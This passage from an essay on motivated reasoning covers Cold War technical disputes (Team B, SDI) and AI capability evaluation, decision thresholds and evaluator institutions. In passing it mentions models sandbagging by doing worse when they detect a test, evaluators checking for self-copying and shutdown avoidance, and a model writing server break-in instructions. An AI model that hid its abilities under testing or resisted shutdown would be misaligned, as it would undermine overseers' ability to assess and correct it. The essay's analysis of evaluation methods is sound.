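Some of those criticisms were correct. Analysts had predicted that the Soviet Union wouldn't try to match the number of American missiles, and later that it was unlikely to exceed that number by much. Both predictions were wrong, as Wallop noted. An assessment released by the CIA, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, calls the charge that intelligence consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic", but agrees that analysts had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The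 National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints part of the report with a sympathetic introduction, argues that some of the same failings still affect American assessments of rival countries.

The alarming predictions did worse. The panel thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) examined the claim that Moscow was building forces for a first strike on American missiles. It concluded that the outcome of such an attack would have been highly uncertain, and that even a theoretical ability to carry one out probably wouldn't have brought Moscow political gains. Good procedure didn't guarantee correct estimates, either. American intelligence later lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles,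 even though the committee had praised the technical work on such questions.

The panel's reasoning is clearest in its treatment of submarines. It had no evidence that the Soviet Union had a working system for finding submarines by means other than sound, and it took this absence as a sign that such a system might already exist, unnoticed by American intelligence. If finding a system would confirm the threat, and failing to find one would suggest that it was well hidden, neither result could have reassured the panel. This violates Bayes' rule, because if finding a system would raise the probability that it exists, then searching and not finding one must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

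### Whether a missile shield could work

One member of the panel, General Daniel Graham, later proposed a missile defence called High Frontier, which Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* describes as foreshadowing President Reagan's plan. In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) researched lasers, particle beams and interceptors that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The United States would no longer have to rely on threatening retaliation if these defences worked, but it might spend a fortune and provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles if they didn't.

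In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the programme on computing. He had worked on military software for years and had no objection to defence work. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the shield's software. Programmers couldn't write an accurate specification, because they didn't know what missiles, decoys and tactics the enemy would use. They couldn't test the program realistically without a nuclear war, and during an attack they would have only minutes to fix it. He also argued that large programs never work properly the first time people use them in earnest, as the shield's software would have to.

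Parnas also considered whether a mathematical proof could replace testing. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but it doesn't help if the specification leaves out the decoy the enemy launches. AI systems can now write and check proofs far longer than anyone could have managed in 1985. That weakens his point that such proofs were impractical, but not his point about specifications.

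The rest of the panel disagreed with Parnas and thought the software was feasible if designers built a loose network whose parts could keep working when others failed. Supporters also described the shield as a series of layers. If three layers each stopped 80% of the warheads that reached them, 0.8% would get through, or 80 of the Soviet Union's roughly 10,000. That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which Parnas didn't accept. If there were a 10% chance of a shared fault disabling all three layers, an average of about 1,070 warheads would get through.

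Much of the disagreement was about what "work" meant. A shield that stops 90% of 10,000 warheads lets through 1,000, enough to destroy every large American city. The same shield might protect many American missiles, so a Soviet planner couldn't be sure of destroying them. Parnas was judging the shield that Reagan had described. By 1987 officials were planning a first stage that would only disrupt an attack, and they could call it a success even if it let through enough warheads to be a catastrophe by Reagan's standard.

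Critics made mistakes in their own favour. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had also led the criticism of reactor cooling, estimated in 1984 that the missile shield would need 2,400 laser satellites. It later cut the figure to 800 and then to about 300. The physicist Robert Jastrow, who supported the programme, used such errors to argue that the critics' politics had affected their physics. His argument had some merit, since people check a surprising number less carefully when it helps their case. But correcting the number didn't make the shield practical, because nobody knew how to build even one of the lasers.

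The American Physical Society published a more careful assessment in 1987. The study group had access to secret data, and some members worked at military or weapons laboratories. They studied only directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, and left out interceptor rockets and the software. They found that every candidate weapon needed to improve by a factor of 100 or more in power and beam quality. Even in the best case, they wrote, it would take at least ten years of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. They didn't say the weapons were impossible, so supporters could use the study to argue for research and opponents to argue for giving up.

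Later evidence supports the study. SDI ended in 1993 after spending about $30 billion, without putting any weapons in orbit. In 2010 a laser on a large aircraft destroyed a missile in a test, but the defence secretary, Robert Gates, had already said that a useful version would need to be 20 to 30 times more powerful. The ground-based interceptors that the United States deployed are meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea, and have hit their targets in only a little over half of tests.

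### Thresholds, worst cases and the burden of proof

| Dispute | What people could measure | What they had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Whether emergency cooling worked in a test | How small the chance of a serious accident had to be |
| Test detection | The seismic signal from a few explosions | Whether the network had to catch every test, and how much cheating to assume |
| Soviet forces | Missiles and bombers already built | Whether to plan for the likeliest Soviet aims or the worst ones |
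| Missile defence | The power of existing lasers | How many warheads could get through, and whether supporters or critics had to prove their case |

False measurements played a part. The US Atomic Energy Commission at first announced that seismographs had detected the Rainier test no farther than 250 miles away, which made a test ban look impossible to police. It had to correct the figure to 2,300 miles after people noticed that a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. In the 1980s, scientists working on an X-ray laser for SDI overestimated its brightness because contaminated mirrors distorted their instrument readings. Other people could check these claims, and they exposed the errors fairly quickly. But the argument about whether a missile shield had to be nearly perfect went on for years because no measurement could settle it.

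Bethe and Teller disagreed about both test detection and missile defence. Bethe supported a test ban and was hopeful about detecting tests, while Teller opposed a ban and doubted that the United States could detect cheating. On missile defence, Teller was hopeful and promoted the X-ray laser, while Bethe opposed SDI and doubted that a shield would work. In both disputes, each man's technical judgment supported the policy he preferred. General optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain their judgments, because each man was hopeful about one technology and doubtful about the other.

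We would expect this pattern from motivated reasoning, but it isn't proof of it. Both men also had technical reasons, and their views on what was feasible may have helped shape their views on policy. Bethe's preference evidently didn't stop him from accepting Latter's calculation that tests could be hidden. He explained the method to the Soviet delegation at Geneva, although it hurt the case for the ban he wanted.

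A demanding threshold or a worst-case assumption can be reasonable rather than biased. A missile that gets through can destroy a city, so it makes sense to ask more of a missile shield than of a weather forecast. Changing standards to suit the conclusion is more suspicious. Someone who says that a test ban is worthless unless it catches every violation, but that a missile shield is worth building even if it stops only some warheads, needs to explain the difference. So does someone who accepts an imperfect ban but demands a perfect shield. There may be a good explanation, since an imperfect shield can still deter an attack and an imperfect ban can still slow an arms race, but neither side should apply the lenient standard only to its own proposal.

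### What AI researchers can test

The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because people who dispute what a model can do now can test it. They therefore have far less excuse for disagreeing than Teller and Bethe had. Nobody could stage a nuclear war to test a missile shield, or run a reactor for 20,000 years to see how often it melted down, but anyone with access to a language model can give it a problem and then a slightly different one. Other researchers could rerun Apple's puzzles without the impossible ones, and a government institute could check Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking.

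Even with direct tests, people can disagree about the threshold for success. Hong and colleagues counted even the best models' work as a failure because it fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Someone who wants a cheap first draft could accept every grade that Epoch gave and still call the same work a success.

No one can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a forecast of AI capabilities in 2030 depends on how fast researchers will improve their methods, much as the case for a test ban in 1959 depended on how fast seismology would improve. Supporters of the ban were right about seismographs, but supporters of SDI who expected quick progress with lasers were wrong. Knowing that technology usually improves would have been little help in predicting which group was right.

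Rare dangers are hard to test for, even in a model that people already use. If a model goes through 10,000 independent trials without causing a disaster, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, a rate below that limit could still mean up to about 300,000 disasters. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a disaster, and the trials would have to resemble real use, including use by people trying to cause harm.

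After 10,000 clean trials, a company can truthfully say that its critics have no evidence of a serious danger, and a critic can truthfully say that the company hasn't shown the model to be safe. Which of these statements should decide the policy depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as it did for reactors and missile shields. Still, the critic has to accept that the clean trials are some evidence of safety. Treating them only as a sign that the model hides its abilities well repeats Team B's mistake about Soviet submarine detection, unless there is separate evidence of hiding, such as the model doing worse when it can tell that it is being tested.

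## How analysts can keep capability assessment separate from policy

A company and its critic can agree that a model completed 10,000 trials without a failure and still disagree about whether to call it safe. Some philosophers of science argue that analysts can't leave policy out completely when they report what a model can do, because anyone who accepts a claim has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

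### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. No amount of evidence makes either certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that it is probable enough. She should want much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone.

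Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. How much of it is acceptable depends on how harmful each error would be. This doesn't justify wishful thinking, since hoping that a drug is safe is no evidence that it is. The potential harm affects how much evidence a scientist should demand, but it doesn't change which conclusion the evidence supports.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that scientists risk error long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. One of its examples is a study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours in slides of the females' livers. Other pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the tumour count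 changed each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted.

Dioxin looks safer when a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless than when the pathologist calls every one cancerous. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 review. This would have left the public less well protected if the pathologists had missed real cancers, but companies had been paying for needless precautions if earlier reviewers had seen cancers that weren't there.

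Suppose an AI model writes instructions for breaking into a server but leaves out a step that most programmers could supply. An evaluator has to decide whether that counts as a pass, and someone who later reads that the model succeeded in 30% of trials can't tell how many of those successes were missing such a step.

### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

In *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk?*, Henschen sets out Rudner's argument in four steps, starting with the premise that scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) denies that premise. He thinks scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it.

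In his example, a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a laboratory that simply accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe will serve one of them badly. Applying the child's standard to both would deprive the monkey of a vaccine that is safe enough for it. If the laboratory reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard.

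Rudner had already answered this by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he admitted that the objection was serious and that the difficulties with his view might be fatal.

An error in a probability usually matters less than an error in a verdict. An official who would act on anything above 10% will act whether an analyst reports 20% or 23%. Douglas's problem is harder to avoid because borderline decisions about the data affect the probability before anyone reports it. An analyst can partly fix this by reporting results both ways, such as a 30% success rate if near misses count and 18% if they don't.

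There may also be no single probability worth reporting. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that AI risk resembles this die more than an ordinary one, because ignorance matters more than randomness, and it recommends methods that report both the lower and upper bounds.

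### A threshold for calling a model dangerous

Suppose an analyst thinks a model is dangerous with probability *p*. If she treats it as dangerous and it isn't, she raises a false alarm. If she treats it as safe and it is dangerous, she misses a danger. Her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm) if she treats the model as dangerous, and *p* × C(miss) if she treats it as safe. Treating it as dangerous is therefore cheaper when

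*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If missing a real capability is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for concluding that a model has the capability is a probability of 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1. Two analysts who agree that the probability is 0.2 can therefore reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the errors differently.

| | Both errors cost 1 | False alarm costs 1, miss costs 9 |
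|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of treating the model as dangerous | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Expected cost of treating the model as safe | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Verdict | Safe | Dangerous |

Two analysts can agree about what a model can do but reach different verdicts on it because they disagree about how bad the possible outcomes would be. Someone who hears only the verdicts will think they disagree about the model. Analysts can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, for example if one thinks danger is likely and the other thinks it is unlikely but would be terrible.

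The rule also works with a range of probabilities. If the evidence about a model were like CSET's die, the chance that it is dangerous would be between 17% and 67%. That whole range is above 10%, the threshold for an analyst who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she can reach a verdict. Her colleague, whose threshold of 50% falls inside the range, should say that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

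Working backwards from a verdict to how the analyst weighs each kind of error can help reveal bias. Someone who sees a 5% chance that a model is dangerous and still calls it dangerous must think a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be reasonable, but she should be willing to weigh the errors similarly for a comparable danger from a technology she likes. Someone who puts the chance at 40% and calls the model safe must think a false alarm is at least two-thirds as bad as a miss. If a miss could kill people, he should have to explain why.

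### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The worry was that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a set level of capability, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* also reported that the company couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

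The safeguards used extra computing power to monitor requests and answers, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Missing a real danger could have helped someone carry out a mass killing. That harm is so much greater that even a small probability of danger is a good reason to act, although the announcement doesn't give a probability or a figure for either harm.

Anthropic kept its assessment of Opus 4 separate from its policy by admitting that it didn't know whether the model had the capability and explaining what it would do in the meantime. It also said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The decision to apply them is therefore poor evidence of what Opus 4 could do. A campaigner who cites it as proof that the model could help build a weapon is mistaking a precaution for a test result. A sceptic can fairly point out that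 strict safeguards also make a product look powerful, but that doesn't show that the model was harmless.

### Splitting a claim into parts

An analyst can separate a mixed claim into a measurement, an explanation, a forecast and a recommendation. She writes each as its own sentence and notes what evidence would change her mind about it. She often has to fill in what the speaker left out.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast. In that analysis, guests left unstated 43% of the value judgments and 40% of the definitions their arguments relied on, but only 9% of the factual premises and 5% of the forecasts. About three-quarters of their conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. A listener could therefore confirm every fact a guest states and still miss the source of a disagreement.

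In one comparison, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. More evidence could help with those two disagreements. It probably wouldn't help with their disagreements about how much to value progress and stability, or whether a change that is good on average still calls for government action.

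Splitting a claim shows people what they disagree about, but there is little evidence that it makes them less biased. Koçak and colleagues expect it to help observers and policymakers more than the people arguing. Someone with a strong motive can also split a claim neatly and still put all their bias into the forecast, which is hard to check.

### Fixing definitions and tests before the results

Evaluators can also decide what will count as success before they see any results. Medicine offers the best evidence that this matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but a likely cause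 is that researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the results.

AI evaluators can make a model look weak or strong by choosing how many attempts to allow after they have seen the results. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of independent attempts. If evaluators give it one attempt, it will probably fail. If they give it ten and count any success, it has an 89% chance of passing, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. One attempt may be the right test for a tool that a hospital will rely on, while ten may be right for judging what a hacker who can keep trying could do with the model.

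A plan registered before testing should set the number of attempts, the tools and time the model gets, the pass mark and the treatment of borderline answers. It should also define words such as "reason" and "autonomous". But registering a plan doesn't make the test a good one. If Apple's researchers had registered their River Crossing puzzles in advance, the larger ones would still have been impossible to solve. Tests also become outdated quickly as models improve. Evaluators should be free to correct a plan, but they should publish the original, the date of each change and the reason for it.

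### Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

Analysts who worry that their policy views will distort how they read a result can write down beforehand which policy they would favour at each level of capability. For example, an official might write that she would support licences for open-weight models if one could take over a well-defended company network without human help, and voluntary testing if none could. This makes it harder for her to decide, after seeing the result, that network attacks were never important.

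Lilley and Wheaton's hypothetical-fact experiment showed that answering a hypothetical question helps mainly with that exact question, and that the effect weakens within a week. An official who has said what she would believe about a model's hacking skills should therefore separately say what she would do about them, and keep a written record of both answers.

Organisations can go back on written commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When it applied the third level to Opus 4 in May 2025, its public policy didn't define the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

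The revision may have been an improvement, since a company learns more about its models as it builds them. But a commitment can't restrain a company that is free to rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. A commitment would be a stronger safeguard if an outside body held the original and had to approve changes, or if changes took effect only after the next model's release.

### Hiding or swapping the labels

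Hemesath and Tepe used neutral labels in their tables to measure how well people read data when they had no side to favour. Analysts can use the same idea on themselves. A colleague can remove the company and model names from a report before anyone judges its methods, or mix answers from people and models so that graders don't know which are which.

Celniker and Ditto (2024) found that partisans rated a study's methods worse if they disliked its results than if they hadn't seen the results. It therefore makes sense for analysts to judge a study's methods before reading its results, or to imagine the results reversed if they already know them. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. Asking people to be fair and unbiased didn't help. Asking them whether they would have judged each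 study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion largely removed their bias toward the study that supported their view. The participants were students, and lobbyists may find this exercise harder.

Hiding labels works badly when graders can infer them from the evidence. In the dioxin study, the two highest doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers, so pathologists could recognise those slides. Douglas notes that the same slides contained most of the borderline growths. Graders may also recognise a language model by its style, or guess that an answer with spelling mistakes came from a human. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess the source of each answer. If they guess right much more often than chance, the labels weren't really hidden.

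### Scored forecasts

Nobody can check most forecasts about AI yet, but if forecasters publish probabilities, others can score them once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

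If an analyst believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when she reports what she believes. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will be able to run a laboratory by 2030 but reports 50% to alarm lawmakers, her expected score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25.

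In Khanna and Sood's experiment, small payments for correct answers removed part of the political bias, which is some evidence that scoring helps. But the penalty for exaggerating a small probability is tiny, and small probabilities matter most in arguments about catastrophes. An analyst who believes there is a 0.1% chance of disaster and reports 1% makes the danger look ten times as great, yet her expected score worsens by less than 0.0001. Someone who wants a law badly enough would accept that penalty. Also, nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use the result.

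A good record in one field doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, about AI and other dangers. According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 showed that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to results on AI tests that later happened. Because these results all reflected the same fast progress, failing to predict them is weaker evidence of poor judgment than the same number of unrelated mistakes would be. It does show that people with no company to promote can still be wrong about AI by a wide margin.

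### Studies designed by opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the test in advance. This avoids the main fault of Team B, whose members all came from one side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Half were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and half were experts concerned about AI. They read background material, discussed it online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds.

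The two groups barely changed their forecasts. The median sceptic initially gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Many people who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so they hadn't simply ignored each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

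The sceptics and the concerned participants also agreed about long-run capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics thought around 2450. Much of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do and how well society would respond. An analyst who assumed that the sceptics expected AI to stay limited because they thought the risk was low would have been wrong.

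One of the most informative questions was whether an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer to one of the top questions should close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Another informative question was whether participants' peers would change their minds. Participants who would update on this could be making sensible use of other people's knowledge or showing group loyalty.

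Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of the last group had learned when each side's theory holds, which is useful even if nobody gives up a theory. However, people may remember themselves as more open-minded than they were, and the survey doesn't include scientists who refuse to work with opponents.

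A test that both sides accept can also fail to address their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to peripheral questions. Similarly, people who disagree about whether an AI model will seek power could easily agree to test whether it solves a puzzle with ten disks.

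One relatively easy method is for analysts who disagree to write a joint statement. In November 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had written a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They agreed that models would probably soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI companies should be more transparent. Policymakers can use a statement like this to identify measures that don't depend on which side is right, but the signatories choose what to include and can leave out the points that divide them most.

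### Institutions that report to governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a rule that its reports should be relevant to policy but neutral about it. Its scientists can estimate how much warming a carbon tax would prevent, but they shouldn't recommend the tax. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later but also lets them remove inconvenient ones. In 2014 they cut figures showing emissions by countries' income group from the summary of the report on reducing emissions, though the material stayed in the longer report. The rule also hasn't stopped American conservatives and liberals from disagreeing about climate science, so a neutral report doesn't eliminate solution aversion among its readers.

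American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which forbids them from shaping their assessments to support a policy. They must distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgments, consider alternatives, and explain what they are unsure about. The directive also defines words such as "likely" as ranges of probability, in this case 55 to 80%. Numerical probabilities make it possible to check analysts' accuracy. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious. The result is encouraging, but most of those forecasts were probably easier to check than a claim that a model understands what it writes.

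For AI, the nearest equivalent to the IPCC is the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by 30 countries and several international organisations. It reviews the evidence and doesn't recommend policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that wait for strong evidence of a danger may act too late (a miss), and those that act early may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary (a false alarm). The report can describe both risks without weighing them against each other. But focusing on AI's risks is still a choice, and it will give readers less reason to worry about losing AI's benefits.

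Outside evaluators need to see the systems they assess. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks, but unlike those examiners, METR's staff don't have a regulator's legal powers behind them. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

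*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements should make it harder for OpenAI to hide an unwelcome result. The evaluators still have motives of their own, however. Organisations that exist to find dangers have a reason to find some, and if they depend on a company's permission they also have a reason not to embarrass it. Governments could reduce both problems by choosing the evaluators and guaranteeing their access.

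### Debiasing politicians

Even when an assessment is fair, the decision-makers who read it may be harder to debias than the public. In *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*, Christensen and Moynihan ran survey experiments on politicians and ordinary citizens. Both groups tended to interpret policy information to fit their existing attitudes. Politicians who had to justify their answers relied more on their attitudes and less on the information, and became more likely to get the answer wrong.

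In an experiment on an American energy law, having to justify a position made ordinary people judge the law by its content. Politicians have more practice at defending positions, so asking them for reasons may instead prompt them to argue a case. An AI agency would probably do better to ask officials what a test result shows before asking them to defend a policy.

Nathan Lee's *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. In a national survey, Lee presented American state and local policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates. Some of the findings favored Democratic positions and others Republican ones. Officials in both parties shifted their beliefs and policy preferences toward the evidence, even when it didn't suit their side.

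The two studies are compatible because Lee gave officials clear conclusions that experts had already reached, while Christensen and Moynihan asked participants to interpret the information themselves, which left more room for error. Officials may therefore be more likely to accept a plain statement that a model broke into six versions of a browser than to read a table of benchmark scores correctly. But for most forecasts about AI, analysts have no established expert finding to give them.

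### Rewriting a claim about reasoning

A columnist might write, "Chatbots don't reason, they just predict words, so the warnings are hype and we don't need licences." The table splits this argument into claims he could defend separately. Its probability and costs are invented.

| Part | Rewritten claim | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Models have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but none of the six that Epoch AI tested most recently met its standard for an employee | New test results |
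| Explanation | Models produce one word after another, and I doubt that this amounts to understanding | Research on what happens inside models |
| Forecast | There is a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 an open-weight model will let an amateur shut down a hospital's computers | New models, better defences and the columnist's record on earlier forecasts |
| Recommendation | Needless licences would be about as bad as a missed danger, so I would support them only if that chance were above 50% | Better estimates of what licences and attacks would cost, or different values |

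The columnist can still oppose licences, but his doubts about understanding no longer support his position, since a model could shut down a hospital without understanding anything. A reader who accepts his first three claims but thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad as needless licences should favour licences, because 20% is above her threshold of 10%.

A campaigner who writes that AI "now outthinks the best mathematicians, so it must have a licence" would have to make the same changes. She would need to include AI's failures at office work in her measurement as well as the theorems, and to estimate the danger to hospitals separately, because a proof about prime numbers is little evidence of that danger.
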